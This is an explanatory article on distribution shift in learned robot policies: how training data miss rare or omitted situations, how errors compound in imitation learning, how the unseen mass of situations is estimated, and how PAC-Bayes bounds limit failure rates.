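# Distribution shift in learned robot policies: why training environments can miss the situations that cause failures

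## Policies, environments and how training can differ from use

A robot policy is the rule that turns a robot's sensor readings into actions. In a learned policy, the rule is usually a neural network, and engineers fit it to data instead of writing it by hand. The data come from a limited number of places and occasions, but the robot is then used in many others. Distribution shift is any difference between how often conditions occur in training and how often they occur in use. It is one reason a policy that does well in tests can fail in use, and other causes call for different remedies.

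### Basic terms

A wheeled delivery robot carries parcels along pavements from a depot to people's doors. Its policy receives camera images and distance measurements several times a second and outputs a speed and a steering angle. Each trip is a run, and the run's environment is everything outside the robot that affects the trip, such as kerbs, parked bicycles, rain and pedestrians. Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2020), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, use "environment" in the same wide sense, which also covers a gust of wind that hits a drone and the object a robot arm has to grasp.

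The formal set-up treats environments as draws from a probability distribution. Nobody can write this distribution down, so engineers work from a sample of N environments. They run the policy in an environment for up to T time steps and give the run a cost between 0 and 1. For the delivery robot, the cost could be 1 if the parcel fails to arrive or the robot hits something, and 0 otherwise. The expected cost is then the average failure rate across the distribution.

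The training distribution gives the probability of drawing each environment for the training set, and the deployment distribution gives the probability that the robot encounters it in use. In the basic set-up, the two distributions are identical and each training environment is drawn independently. This condition is called i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed).

A situation is a class of environments that share a feature affecting success, such as a construction barrier across the pavement. A situation's conditional failure rate is the share of runs in it that fail. If every environment belongs to exactly one situation on a list, the average failure rate is the sum, over the list, of each situation's probability times its conditional failure rate.

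Suppose a barrier blocks the way in 0.5% of runs, and the robot fails at every barrier and nowhere else. The average failure rate is 0.005 × 1 + 0.995 × 0 = 0.005, so the robot succeeds 99.5% of the time. A second robot that fails at random in 0.5% of runs, regardless of the situation, has the same success rate. After a failed delivery, the second robot succeeds on the next attempt 99.5% of the time, while the first keeps failing for as long as the barrier is there, and the people who live behind it receive nothing. Telling the two robots apart requires counting failures by situation, which someone can do only if they have already thought of barriers as a category.

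The average also depends on the mix of environments. In a district where barriers block 10% of runs, the first robot fails 10% of the time with the same policy.

### Rare situations and omitted situations

A finite training set may miss, by chance, a situation that is rare in deployment. Suppose the company gathers its training runs on real orders, at all hours and in all seasons, with human drivers steering the robots remotely. Training and deployment then share one distribution, but a burst water main still may not have occurred during the first thousand trips. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) point out in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* that a model can predict poorly on rare inputs even when the test and training distributions are equal, because the finite sample represented those inputs badly. They distinguish this from distributional shift, a notion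 they find better suited to averages over a whole population than to judging whether a particular prediction can be trusted.

An omitted situation is one that data collection leaves out or under-represents, however common it is in deployment. If the company's drivers work only in daylight, the training set contains no data from after dark, although a large share of winter deliveries may take place then. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a delivery drone whose vision model is trained on daytime images and then used at night. They class this as covariate shift, in which the frequency of inputs changes but the right answer for each input stays the same.

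Enough further runs from the same distribution will eventually include a rare event such as a burst water main, but even ten times as many daytime runs will include none at night. The training set looks the same in both cases because the situation is simply absent, so telling the two kinds of gap apart requires knowing how the data was collected. A situation can also be missing for both reasons, as when barriers are uncommon and drivers are told to keep away from roadworks.

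### Errors that the policy adds itself

Many robots learn by imitating an expert, usually a person at the controls. In behaviour cloning, the simplest form of this method, engineers train a network to predict the expert's action from the sensor data recorded during demonstrations. The trained policy can encounter unfamiliar inputs even on the same street and in the same weather as the demonstrations, because its own actions determine what its sensors receive next. For example, a delivery robot might drift ten centimetres towards the kerb. The demonstrations contain few views from there, so its next prediction is a little worse, and it drifts further.

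Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting error can grow with the square of the run's length. Let ε be the probability of a wrong action in the states that the expert visits, and T the number of steps. If mistakes didn't affect later steps, a run would contain εT of them on average. In the worst case, the robot never recovers from its first mistake. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short version of the argument for this case. The first mistake happens at step t with probability ε(1−ε)^(t−1), and that step and all later ones, T−t+1 in total, count as errors. Summed over all t, the expected number of errors is about εT²/2 when εT is small. With ε = 0.001, a run of 100 steps has 4.9 expected errors, and a run of 200 steps has 18.8, nearly four times as many. If mistakes didn't affect later steps, the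 expected numbers would be 0.1 and 0.2.

The theorem's bound is slightly looser. If each step has a cost between 0 and 1, the policy's total cost exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. In some problems the extra cost does grow quadratically with T, so no better general bound exists for this way of learning.

The standard remedy is to collect corrections on the policy's own runs. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced the version that most later work follows, an algorithm called DAgger (for "dataset aggregation"). Engineers first train a policy on ordinary demonstrations. They then let it drive, record the states it reaches, and ask the expert for the right action in each one. They add these answers to the data, retrain on all of it, and repeat. After enough rounds, the extra cost is at most about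 uTε, where ε is now the error rate on the policies' own states and u is the most extra cost that a single wrong action can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is a small constant and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. If the expert can't recover, as when the delivery robot tips off a kerb onto its side, u can be as large as T, and the extra cost can again grow quadratically.

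Two papers co-authored by Ross and Bagnell share a test case that isolates the effect well, because training and testing take place on the same racetrack. In the game Super Tux Kart, the track floats in space and the kart can fall off at any point. Ross and colleagues found that more laps by the human expert did not reduce falls under behaviour cloning. The laps were all much alike and contained hardly any recoveries. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling after 15 rounds of training, at one lap per round. In Super Mario Bros., behaviour cloning often left Mario stuck against an obstacle. The expert, a planning program, always jumped from some distance away, so the data contained no examples of what to do right beside an obstacle.

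Foster, Block and Misra (2024) later proved, in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, that training on demonstrations alone can keep the growth of error linear in the length of the run. This holds if the expert always acts the same way in the same state, the policy uses the same parameters at every time step, the class of candidate policies contains the expert, and training uses the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy for giving low probability to the expert's action. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) reply that such proofs require the policy to match the expert more closely than is possible when a deterministic expert's actions are continuous, as speeds and steering angles are. They prove that the error of smooth, deterministic policies can then grow exponentially with the length of the run, even in a stable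 system, where disturbances die out by themselves. However, Foster and colleagues saw no growth in error on a simulated walking robot with continuous actions, which suggests that the exponential cases are not typical.

Expert corrections are not always necessary. Simchowitz and colleagues show that plain behaviour cloning suffices if the demonstrations are spread widely enough over the possible states. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove results for two other methods that do not require returning to the expert after the demonstrations. In action chunking, the policy predicts a short sequence of actions and carries it out before observing again, which works when the system is stable by itself. For systems without this stability, they add random noise to the expert's actions during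 the demonstrations, so that the data include the expert's recoveries from small disturbances.

It is hard to say in general how much of a real policy's failure rate comes from compounding errors. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) trained policies in simulation to screw a leg onto a table. Compounding errors played a significant role in failures with 100 demonstrations and a modest one with 200 or more. Three rounds of corrections, each with 40 new demonstrations, mostly repaired missed insertions and screwing failures. When the policy had learned from a demonstrator with human-like pauses and repeated alignments, the robot still idled in some runs after the corrections or kept repeating a movement, such as lining up with the leg during pick-up. Two frames of history are too few to show how long the robot has already paused, and corrections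 from the same demonstrator contain the same pauses.

Developers of current systems still use corrections. Many of these systems are vision-language-action models (VLAs), large neural networks that map camera images and a written instruction to robot actions. In *DeMaVLA* (2026), a person watches a laundry-folding robot, takes over when it enters an unsafe, unstable or clearly poor state, and steers it back. The corrections are then added to the training data. *RePO-VLA* (2026) uses a related method that learns from recoveries. Its success rate at folding a towel rose from 30% to 60% with twice the original amount of data, and to 70% with four times the original amount. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) combined human corrections with reinforcement learning, which trains on the outcomes of the robot's unaided attempts, and roughly halved the failure rate on some of its hardest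 tasks.

An operator's corrections cover only the environments where the policy is run. If an operator corrects a delivery robot on dry pavements in June, the robot does not learn how to recover when it slips on ice.

### Why data collection leaves situations out

Cost is the most ordinary reason. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey of data for robot arms and hands, notes that real-robot data require hardware, operators or automated pipelines, repeated scene resets, maintenance and safety supervision. Many datasets remain concentrated on specific robots, tasks and environments. Similarly, the delivery company might collect data from a few robots near the depot, during office hours, on streets where it already has permission. Such omissions tend to occur together. A team that collects data only near the depot on weekday mornings misses darkness, weekend crowds and the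 hilly suburbs.

Training data also tends to leave out situations that are too dangerous to record. Majumdar and colleagues note that engineers can evaluate a policy on the physical robot when the task is not safety-critical, such as grasping. The tasks in which a failure would do the most harm are therefore likely to have the least real data about failure. For example, engineers would not send an untested delivery robot towards running children to collect data. Human corrections do not fill this gap, because a careful operator takes over before a collision, and the data then lacks the states that would have followed.

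Filtering demonstrations can also make training differ from use. Behaviour cloning normally starts from successful demonstrations, so someone has to decide which ones count. *Visible Touch* (2026) recorded 400 demonstrations by remote control from a smartphone and found that reviewing the recordings afterwards for success "biased the dataset toward shorter, less recoverable trajectories". It dropped success as a criterion and kept 397, rejecting only three in which the operator had never moved the robot. With a pavement robot, a reviewer might delete a trip as untidy even though it shows the operator rocking a stuck wheel free.

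Automatic filters deserve the same suspicion, though there is less evidence about them. The *Data Pyramid* survey pools about 10,200 hours of data and checks it for abrupt motion, extreme values and inconsistent readings. These checks flag only 1.3% of the recorded time, but they could flag a large share of a particular situation, such as hard contact, if it tends to trip them. The release includes the flagged frames so that users can choose a different filter.

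Simulation avoids most of the cost and all of the physical danger, but a simulator contains only what its designers put in. If nobody has modelled barrier tape, no simulated trip will include it. Majumdar and colleagues call it extremely challenging to specify a distribution over real environments, which is why they work from examples, and Sinha and colleagues observe that designers cannot anticipate every obstacle a delivery drone will have to avoid. Designers also choose how to simulate the physics. Zeng and colleagues used two different simulators for a task of pushing a T-shaped block, and warn that the choice of simulator can materially affect how such a block moves.

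### A situation that becomes common

The division into rare situations, omitted situations and the policy's own errors can become less clear over time. Suppose rental scooters blocked the pavement in one run in a thousand when the company collected its data, and by chance the training set contains no such run. Two years later, a rental firm has moved in and scooters block one run in twenty. The robot fails whenever this happens, so its conditional failure rate has stayed at 100%, while its average failure rate from this cause has risen from 0.1% to 5%.

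This situation was rare when the data were collected, and it was missed by bad luck. It is now omitted, because the data set was gathered once, two years ago, and under-weights scooters by a factor of fifty. Its classification changed although nobody changed the data or the policy. The terms therefore need a date and a place of use, since a situation is rare or omitted relative to a particular deployment distribution. The practical test still gives the right answer once these are specified. More recordings from the old period would show scooters once in a thousand runs, whereas new recordings would show them once in twenty, so the company should collect again.

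In the closest published example, which concerns place instead of time, Sinha and colleagues describe a pedestrian detector that moves to a country with more pedestrians. They call this label shift, meaning that the frequency of a class changes while its appearance does not. They also mention a case that doesn't fit the division well, in which a drone's actuators slowly wear out and a learned model of how the drone moves becomes dangerously inaccurate. Nothing outside the robot has changed, and the original data may have been complete for the drone when its actuators were new. The worn drone may well drift into states that no demonstration showed, as it would through compounding errors, but corrections recorded on a drone with new actuators would not help it.

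## What a finite sample of environments reveals about rare situations

If training environments are independent draws from the deployment distribution, the chance that they all miss a rare situation is easy to calculate from the situation's probability in deployment and the number of environments. The same calculation limits what a company can conclude from a long series of successful tests.

### The chance that a situation is absent

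Let p be the probability that a delivery robot's trip involves a burst water main. A single trip avoids one with probability 1−p. Because the trips are independent, these probabilities multiply, and N trips all avoid one with probability (1−p)^N. If a burst main affects one trip in 1,000, a training set of 1,000 trips contains none with probability 0.999^1,000, or 37%. If it affects one trip in 10,000, the probability that the same size training set contains none is 90%.

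For small p, (1−p)^N is close to e^(−Np), so the result depends almost entirely on Np, the expected number of occurrences. A 95% chance of at least one example requires Np to be about 3, which means 3,000 trips for a one-in-1,000 situation and 30,000 for a one-in-10,000 situation. But one example may not be enough to learn from. With 3,000 trips and a one-in-1,000 situation, the chance of fewer than five examples is still 82%.

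A city contains many rare situations, so a data set will usually miss some of them. If 100 situations each affect one trip in 1,000, a set of 3,000 trips has a 5% chance of missing any given one, so it misses five on average.

### What a series of successes shows

Suppose the robot completes N new trips without a failure. If its average failure rate is p, the chance of this is again (1−p)^N. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N), which is about 3/N because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost 3. After 1,000 trips without a failure, the company can state with 95% confidence that the average failure rate is below 0.3%. This means that a robot with a failure rate of 0.3% or more would have had at most a 5% chance of completing all 1,000 trips without a failure.

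The trips must be new, because training may have fitted the policy to the environments in the training set. Bounds that reuse those environments need further mathematics.

The 3/N bound doesn't require sorting trips by situation, but it limits only the average failure rate across all trips. Suppose five of the 1,000 successful trips involved a construction barrier. With N = 5, the exact form of the bound shows that the failure rate at barriers could still be as high as 45%. If none of the trips involved a barrier, the robot could fail at every barrier, and the data would show only that barriers affect fewer than about 0.3% of trips.

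### Test miles for driverless cars

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, applies this calculation to driverless cars. In 2013, human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

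Even cars with half the human death rate would probably fail this test. By the same formula, they would have only a 22% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. Cars as safe as human drivers would have a 5% chance.

Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated the miles needed when some failures occur. Estimating a death rate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Showing that self-driving cars are 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, takes about 11 billion miles. If the true improvement is only 5%, it takes 215 billion miles, or nearly 10,000 years for the fleet of 100.

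| Miles needed, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million miles) | Reported crashes (190 per 100 million miles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| To show a rate no higher than the human one, if no such event occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| To estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| To show a rate 20% below the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

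Crashes and injuries require far fewer miles because they happen more often. A larger fleet would need to drive the same total distance but would finish sooner. On the same schedule, 3,000 cars would cover 275 million miles in about five months. Kalra and Paddock regard their totals as optimistic because they treat the human death rate as exactly known. One year's count is only an estimate, and the rate changes over time; in 1994 it was 1.73 per 100 million miles. They conclude that test driving alone can't show that such cars are safe enough before release, at least for deaths and injuries.

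### The cost of plain sampling

Plain sampling means running the policy in environments drawn from the deployment distribution and counting the failures. If the policy fails with probability p, then N runs produce Np failures on average, with a standard deviation of about √(Np). Dividing the standard deviation by the average gives the relative error, 1/√(Np). For a relative error of 10%, Np must equal 100, so the test needs about 100/p runs. If a robot fails once in 10,000 trips, estimating its failure rate this precisely would take about a million trips.

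This is a fairly loose standard, since the estimate falls within one standard deviation of the true value only about 68% of the time. Being 95% confident that the estimate is within 10% requires 384 failures instead of 100. Kalra and Paddock require only 96 because they accept an error of 20%.

Each tenfold reduction in the failure rate also makes the next measurement ten times as long, and a developer who wants to know whether a software update increased that rate has to measure it again. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues reduce the testing needed in simulation by sampling dangerous conditions more often than they occur and then correcting the estimate for the oversampling.

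### The curse of rarity

Rare events make learning as well as measurement difficult. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of Rarity" for Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that most driving data contain almost no information about the events that matter for safety. They distinguish this from the better-known "curse of dimensionality", the rapid growth in required data as the number of variables increases, but driving has both problems. Most research on unbalanced image data deals with classes that differ in frequency by a factor of about 100. Liu and Feng put the factor at around a million for safety-critical events in traffic.

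Liu and Feng's argument concerns the gradient, which a training program uses to adjust each parameter of the network to improve average performance. The program estimates the gradient by averaging the contributions of many examples. Liu and Feng divide the examples into ordinary events, whose contributions average out to zero, and critical events, which determine the true gradient. The ordinary contributions still vary between examples, so they add noise to the estimate. Replacing each of them with zero would leave the estimate's expected value unchanged, and its variance could only fall.

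To estimate how much filtering would reduce the variance, they assume that the squared size of a contribution is independent of whether the event is critical. Under this assumption, the variance of the ordinary estimate is at least 1/ρ times that of the filtered estimate, where ρ is the share of critical events. If one event in a million is critical, the ordinary estimate's variance is at least a million times as large.

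Liu and Feng consider the assumption reasonable early in training, when the network's parameters are still close to random. It is less convincing later. Once a policy handles ordinary trips well, those trips may contribute very little to the gradient, so filtering them out would remove little noise. Filtering also doesn't add the missing critical examples. If barriers affect one trip in 10,000 and each training step uses 1,000 trips, about 90% of the steps contain no barrier, even before any ordinary trips are removed.

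Selecting the critical events is also difficult. Liu and Feng warn against training on crashes alone, because the program has to compare crashes with near misses. And much of a crash recording may be uninformative, since the danger may begin only when another driver makes a sudden manoeuvre.

### Estimating the probability of everything unseen

The absence formula requires p, which nobody knows for a situation that has never come up. But Good–Turing estimation can use the sample to estimate the total probability of all such situations, called the unseen mass. It divides the number of situations that occur exactly once in the sample by the sample size N. According to *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022), I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed the method during the Second World War while trying to break the Enigma cipher.

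The number of situations seen exactly once, divided by the number of draws, estimates the unseen mass, which is the total probability of the situations not yet seen. A situation of probability p occurs exactly once in N draws with probability Np(1−p)^(N−1), because any one of the N draws can contain it and the other N−1 must not. Summing this over all situations gives the expected number seen once. Dividing by N leaves the sum of p(1−p)^(N−1), which is each situation's probability multiplied by its chance of being absent from N−1 draws. This sum is the expected unseen mass after N−1 draws, not N. *Forking* (2026) states the exact result that the expected number of situations seen once in N+1 draws, divided by N+1, equals the expected unseen mass after N draws. With 1,000 draws the difference is negligible, but with a single draw the uncorrected estimate is always 100%.

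Suppose 1,000 situations each have a probability of 1/10,000, together making up 10% of deployment. The other 90% consists of common situations that every large sample contains many times. After 1,000 trips, each rare situation has about a 90.5% chance of being unseen, so the expected unseen mass is 0.1 × 0.905, or about 9% of deployment. About 95 of the rare situations will have occurred, about 90 of them exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate is therefore about 90/1,000, or 9%. The count of 90 typically varies by about nine between samples, so the estimate is accurate to within roughly one percentage point.

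More data helps slowly in this example. After 10,000 trips, ten times as many, about 3.7% of deployment is still unseen.

*How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) describes the unseen mass as the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind. For the delivery company, it is the chance that the robot's next trip involves a situation absent from the training set. An estimate of the unseen mass doesn't identify the missing situations or show how likely each one is. It also isn't a failure rate, because the policy may cope well with a situation it never met in training.

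### Situations seen too few times

A training set with one example of a burst water main hardly prepares a policy better than a set with none. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) therefore extends the unseen mass to include situations that occur fewer than τ times in the sample, where τ is a number the engineer chooses. The total probability of these situations is the blind-spot mass, and with τ = 1 it equals the unseen mass. In the example above, 1,000 trips leave an unseen mass of 9%, but with τ = 5 the blind-spot mass is almost the whole 10%, because a situation with an expected count of 0.1 almost never occurs five times.

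Pal and colleagues use the blind-spot mass to split a model's accuracy into two parts. Overall accuracy equals the accuracy in well-represented situations times their total probability, plus the accuracy in under-represented situations times the blind-spot mass. The equation alone sets no ceiling on accuracy, although they call the result one. Suppose a robot succeeds in 99% of trips in familiar situations, and unfamiliar ones make up 9% of deployment. Its overall success rate is 90.1% if it fails in every unfamiliar situation and 99% if it does equally well in both. Overall accuracy therefore also depends on how well the policy generalises, which counting training examples can't measure.

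Pal and colleagues took their measurements from wearable motion sensors and hospital records, and did not test any robots. When they divided the sensor data finely by activity, tilt and intensity of movement, 94.9% of the mass lay in situations with fewer than five examples. The figure was also 94.9% for 275 hospital admissions sorted by the first four digits of the main diagnosis code. They take the match as evidence that poor coverage is a general property of deployed machine learning.

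This evidence is weaker than it looks. The paper presents the method as Good–Turing estimation, but its measurements use each situation's share of the sample in place of its true probability. Any situation absent from the sample then gets a probability of zero, so with τ = 1 the blind-spot mass is zero for every data set. The hospital figure means that about 261 of the 275 admissions had a diagnosis code that fewer than five patients shared, which is unsurprising with so few patients and so many possible codes. The two figures could also agree because of how finely the researchers divided each data set.

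### Why repairs may leave most of the risk

Developers often test in a cycle of driving, finding failures and repairing them. Philip Koopman, who researches driverless car safety, argues that this can fail if the world contains very many rare dangers. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed, meaning that each event in the tail is unlikely but the events together have a substantial probability.

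Koopman (2018) gives a numerical example in *Software Risk and Autonomy*. A car encounters an unsafe surprise once per million miles on average, and its developers test it for one billion miles. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles, the car encounters each kind about ten times during testing, and with luck the developers can fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles, the car encounters only about 1% of them during testing. Fixing those raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

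The developers would record about 1,000 surprises in either case, so they can't distinguish the cases by the total. They can distinguish them with Good–Turing estimation, which uses the number of kinds that appear exactly once to estimate how often new kinds will appear. With 100 kinds, nearly every surprise is a repeat, and probably no kind appears exactly once. With 100,000 kinds, about 990 appear exactly once. Dividing 990 by a billion miles gives an estimated rate of one new kind every 1.01 million miles, which is Koopman's figure for the repaired car. The developers could make this estimate before repairing anything.

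Koopman's calculation assumes that every repair works and that it fixes only one kind of surprise. Learned policies can do better than the calculation predicts if training on one situation also helps with similar ones. If each repair in the heavy-tailed case also fixed nine other kinds, the developers would remove about 10% of the risk instead of 1%, and the distance between surprises would rise to 1.11 million miles. They would remove most of the risk only if each repair also fixed dozens of other kinds. But in a later essay, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman warns that retraining a car on a known problem sometimes fails to fix it.

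Whether real roads have such a heavy tail is an empirical question, and Koopman put a question mark after the phrase in his 2018 slide. The later essay treats a heavy tail as the expected case. It gives the plausible reason that many difficult situations are new combinations of ordinary things, and that the number of combinations grows very fast.

Simulating more miles does not necessarily expose a policy to rare events. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, imagine a company that simulates 10 billion miles, bases the simulation on 100 million miles of recorded driving, and checks the results with 10 million miles of road tests. An event that occurs once per 100 million miles has a 37% chance of being absent from the recordings and a 90% chance of being absent from the road tests. If the simulator reproduces only what was recorded, simulating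 10 billion miles does not make the event any more likely to appear.

### Independent samples from an unchanging source

All these formulas treat environments as independent draws. But robots usually collect data in batches, and trips on the same day share the same weather and roadworks. Suppose the company records 50 trips on each of 20 randomly chosen days, and heavy snow covers the city on one day in 100. If the 1,000 trips were independent, the chance of missing snow would be 0.99^1,000, or about 0.004%. Because the sample size for snow is actually 20 days, the chance is 0.99^20, or about 82%.

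Batches also distort Good–Turing estimation, usually by making unseen situations look less likely than they are. If the company happens to record a snowy day, the log contains 50 snowy trips, so snow doesn't count as a situation seen once. The log could easily have missed snow, and it misses other kinds of all-day weather for the same reason, but the low count of situations seen once doesn't reflect this. Counting days instead of trips would correct the problem for weather, but roadworks that last a month would need a longer unit.

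Many robots in a fleet can fail at once, because they may all use the same policy. In *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, Koopman considers a power cut that turns off all the traffic lights. If 98% of the cars handle the situation correctly, 20 cars in a fleet of 1,000 still fail at once. All the miles the fleet drives during the power cut are evidence about only one power cut.

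The formulas also require the policy and its surroundings to stay the same. Strigini (2025), in the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, defends the RAND calculation but points out that it assumes the system and its pattern of use don't change. According to Koopman and Wagner, test programmes commonly break this condition by changing the software partway through, driving mostly easy miles, or avoiding risky conditions that the cars are meant to handle. Tests are meant to lead to repairs, but a repair changes the software, so the miles driven before it are weaker evidence about the repaired car.

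Omitted situations are a more serious problem because Good–Turing estimation cannot detect them. With daylight-only data, it estimates how much of *daytime* driving is still unseen, and that estimate can fall to nearly zero without a single trip after dark. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026), which applies blind-spot mass to logs of business processes, makes the general point that no analysis of a log can recover the probability of situations that occur in deployment but are excluded by the log's source. The company would have to learn about trips after dark from other information, such as its order times.

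### Sorting environments into situations

The Good–Turing estimate also depends on how engineers sort environments into situations. If they sort the 1,000 trips only into dry, rainy and snowy ones, each category may contain many trips, and the estimated probability of an unseen situation is then zero. If they record the weather, street, hour, obstacles and number of pedestrians, nearly every trip may be unique, and the estimate approaches 100% even though the robot and the city are the same. Twenty yes-or-no features allow more than a million combinations, and 1,000 trips can cover at most 0.1% of them.

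Pal and colleagues show the effect in a public data set of human movement. Sorting the recordings by activity gave 14 situations, adding the tilt of the sensor gave 44, and then adding the intensity of movement gave 78. Each finer division of the same recordings raised the blind-spot mass over the range of thresholds they tested. They note that the blind-spot mass measured after merging situations is a lower bound on the mass under the finer division. This bound is useful only if the finer division matters, and some distinctions, such as the colour of a parked car, may not affect whether a trip succeeds.

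The ideal division would separate environments only where the difference affects success. Engineers can't know this division in advance, partly because it depends on the policy. Koopman's essay describes a person holding a pole with a stop sign on it. If the pole is fixed in the ground, a car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and then drive on. If the person is a construction worker holding a portable sign, the car should stay until the worker turns the sign around. A catalogue with entries for "pedestrian", "pole" and "stop sign" would cover everything in both scenes without distinguishing between them.

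A company can still use the estimate for comparisons if it fixes the list of situations before collecting data. If it uses the same list and the same number of independent trips in two districts, it has a reason to collect more data in the district where more situations were seen exactly once. An absolute statement, such as "only 1% of deployment is unseen", means little without the list.

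## Guarantees when training and use share one distribution

Engineers pick a policy because it does well in the training environments, so its results there are usually too optimistic. Suppose they run 50 candidate policies in the same 100 environments, and every candidate has a true failure rate of 10%. If the candidates fail independently of one another, there is a 70% chance that at least one fails in four or fewer of them. If the engineers picked that candidate and reported its failure rate as 4% or less, they would understate the true rate by more than half.

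Majumdar and colleagues developed PAC-Bayes control, which uses results from the training environments to calculate an upper limit on the average failure rate in new ones. The limit is "probably approximately correct" (PAC), meaning that it holds with a chosen probability, such as 99%, and includes a margin of error.

### What the method assumes

The method assumes that the training environments are i.i.d. draws from the deployment distribution. Engineers don't have to know this distribution or list the environments it can produce. Some earlier guarantees for robots in unfamiliar environments instead required that an emergency manoeuvre such as stopping always be available, which can make a robot extremely cautious, or that obstacles be far apart, which is rarely true.

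The method also assumes that engineers can calculate how well any candidate policy performs in every training environment. A recording of a delivery trip is not enough, because another policy would have steered differently and received different images. The company must either simulate each recorded street or send the robot out again under the same conditions. Simulation can be fast. At the 0.01 seconds per run that Majumdar and colleagues report for a simple robot, running 50 policies in 10,000 environments takes about 83 minutes on one processor.

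Under these assumptions, the problem becomes one of supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples with known answers, such as labelled photographs. Statisticians already had bounds on such a program's errors on new examples. For robots, an environment replaces the photograph, the policy's complete run there replaces the program's answer, and the cost of the run replaces the error. Each run counts as one example, so the steps within it don't need to be independent. The cost comes from the policy's own run, so it includes any compounding errors.

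### The prior, the posterior and the bound

PAC-Bayes theory deals with probability distributions over policies. Before seeing any training environments, engineers choose a prior, which gives each candidate policy a probability. After running the candidates, they choose a second distribution, the posterior, which usually favours those that did well. The robot then draws its policy at random from the posterior. Despite its name, the posterior doesn't have to follow Bayes' rule. A poor prior loosens the bound but doesn't invalidate it.

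With probability at least 1−δ over the draw of the training set, the following holds:

C_new(P) ≤ C_train(P) + √( [KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)] / (2N) )

- P₀ is the prior and P is the posterior.
- C_new(P) is the average cost in new environments, taken over both the environments and the policies in P. For costs of 0 or 1, this is the average failure rate.
- C_train(P) is the same average over the N training environments.
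- KL(P‖P₀) is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the posterior departs from the prior. For a finite list of policies, it is the sum of P × ln(P/P₀) over the list.
- δ is the largest acceptable probability of drawing a training set for which the bound is wrong. Majumdar and colleagues use 0.01, which gives 99% confidence.

The square-root term is the penalty for choosing policies after seeing their results. If 50 policies have equal prior probabilities, the KL divergence is zero when their posterior probabilities are also equal, and ln 50, or about 3.9, when one policy has all the posterior probability. It is infinite if any policy has zero prior probability but nonzero posterior probability. At 99% confidence, the penalty for picking one of the 50 policies is 24 percentage points with 100 training environments and 2.6 points with 10,000.

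Majumdar and colleagues choose the posterior that minimises the whole right-hand side, so they accept a slightly worse training result if a better one would move the posterior too far from the prior. For a finite list of policies, standard convex optimisation finds the best posterior. For neural networks, the prior and posterior are normal distributions over the network's weights, and gradient descent adjusts the posterior. A cost that jumps from 0 to 1 at a collision provides no useful gradient. Training therefore uses a smooth substitute, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, but the final bound still counts collisions.

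The published figures come from a tighter version of the bound. For two failure rates a and b, let kl(a‖b) = a ln(a/b) + (1−a) ln((1−a)/(1−b)). In the tighter version, kl(C_train‖C_new) is at most [KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)]/N, and the limit is the largest C_new that satisfies this. Suppose one policy, chosen from 50, fails in 8.3% of 10,000 training environments. The simple version gives an upper limit of 10.9% on its true failure rate, and the tighter version gives 9.8%.

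### Experiments with obstacles, objects and a drone

In the first experiment, a simulated wheeled robot drives for five seconds at 2.5 metres per second through 20 to 40 randomly placed cylinders. It measures distances in 20 directions and turns away from nearby obstacles. The 50 candidate policies weight these directions differently. Majumdar and colleagues estimated the true collision rate from 100,000 further environments.

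| Training environments | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper limit on the failure rate (99% confidence) | 17.8% | 13.5% | 12.1% | 9.6% |
| Estimated true failure rate | 8.7% | 8.4% | 8.8% | 8.3% |

The policies trained on 10,000 environments are hardly better than those trained on 100. The limit improves almost entirely because there is more evidence.

A policy with a lower guarantee can still perform better in new environments. In a second version of the experiment, training could adjust ten numbers freely instead of choosing a policy from a list. With 100 training environments, the guaranteed success rate was 77.6%, compared with 82.2% for the list. In new environments, the freely adjusted policies succeeded 92.5% of the time, compared with 91.3% for those from the list.

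The second task was grasping. A simulated robot arm used a depth camera and a neural network to pick up objects from ShapeNet, a database of more than 50,000 digital shapes. After training on 2,000 objects, the policy had a guaranteed success rate of 70.6%, and it lifted 82.0% of 1,000 new objects. The same network trained without the penalty lifted 78.0% and had no guarantee. Part of the gap between 70.6% and 82.0% arises because it is impossible to average over infinitely many networks. Majumdar and colleagues instead sampled 1,000 from the posterior and added a margin for sampling error. If the training failure rate was about 18%, this margin accounts for about five points of the gap, and a larger sample would have reduced it.

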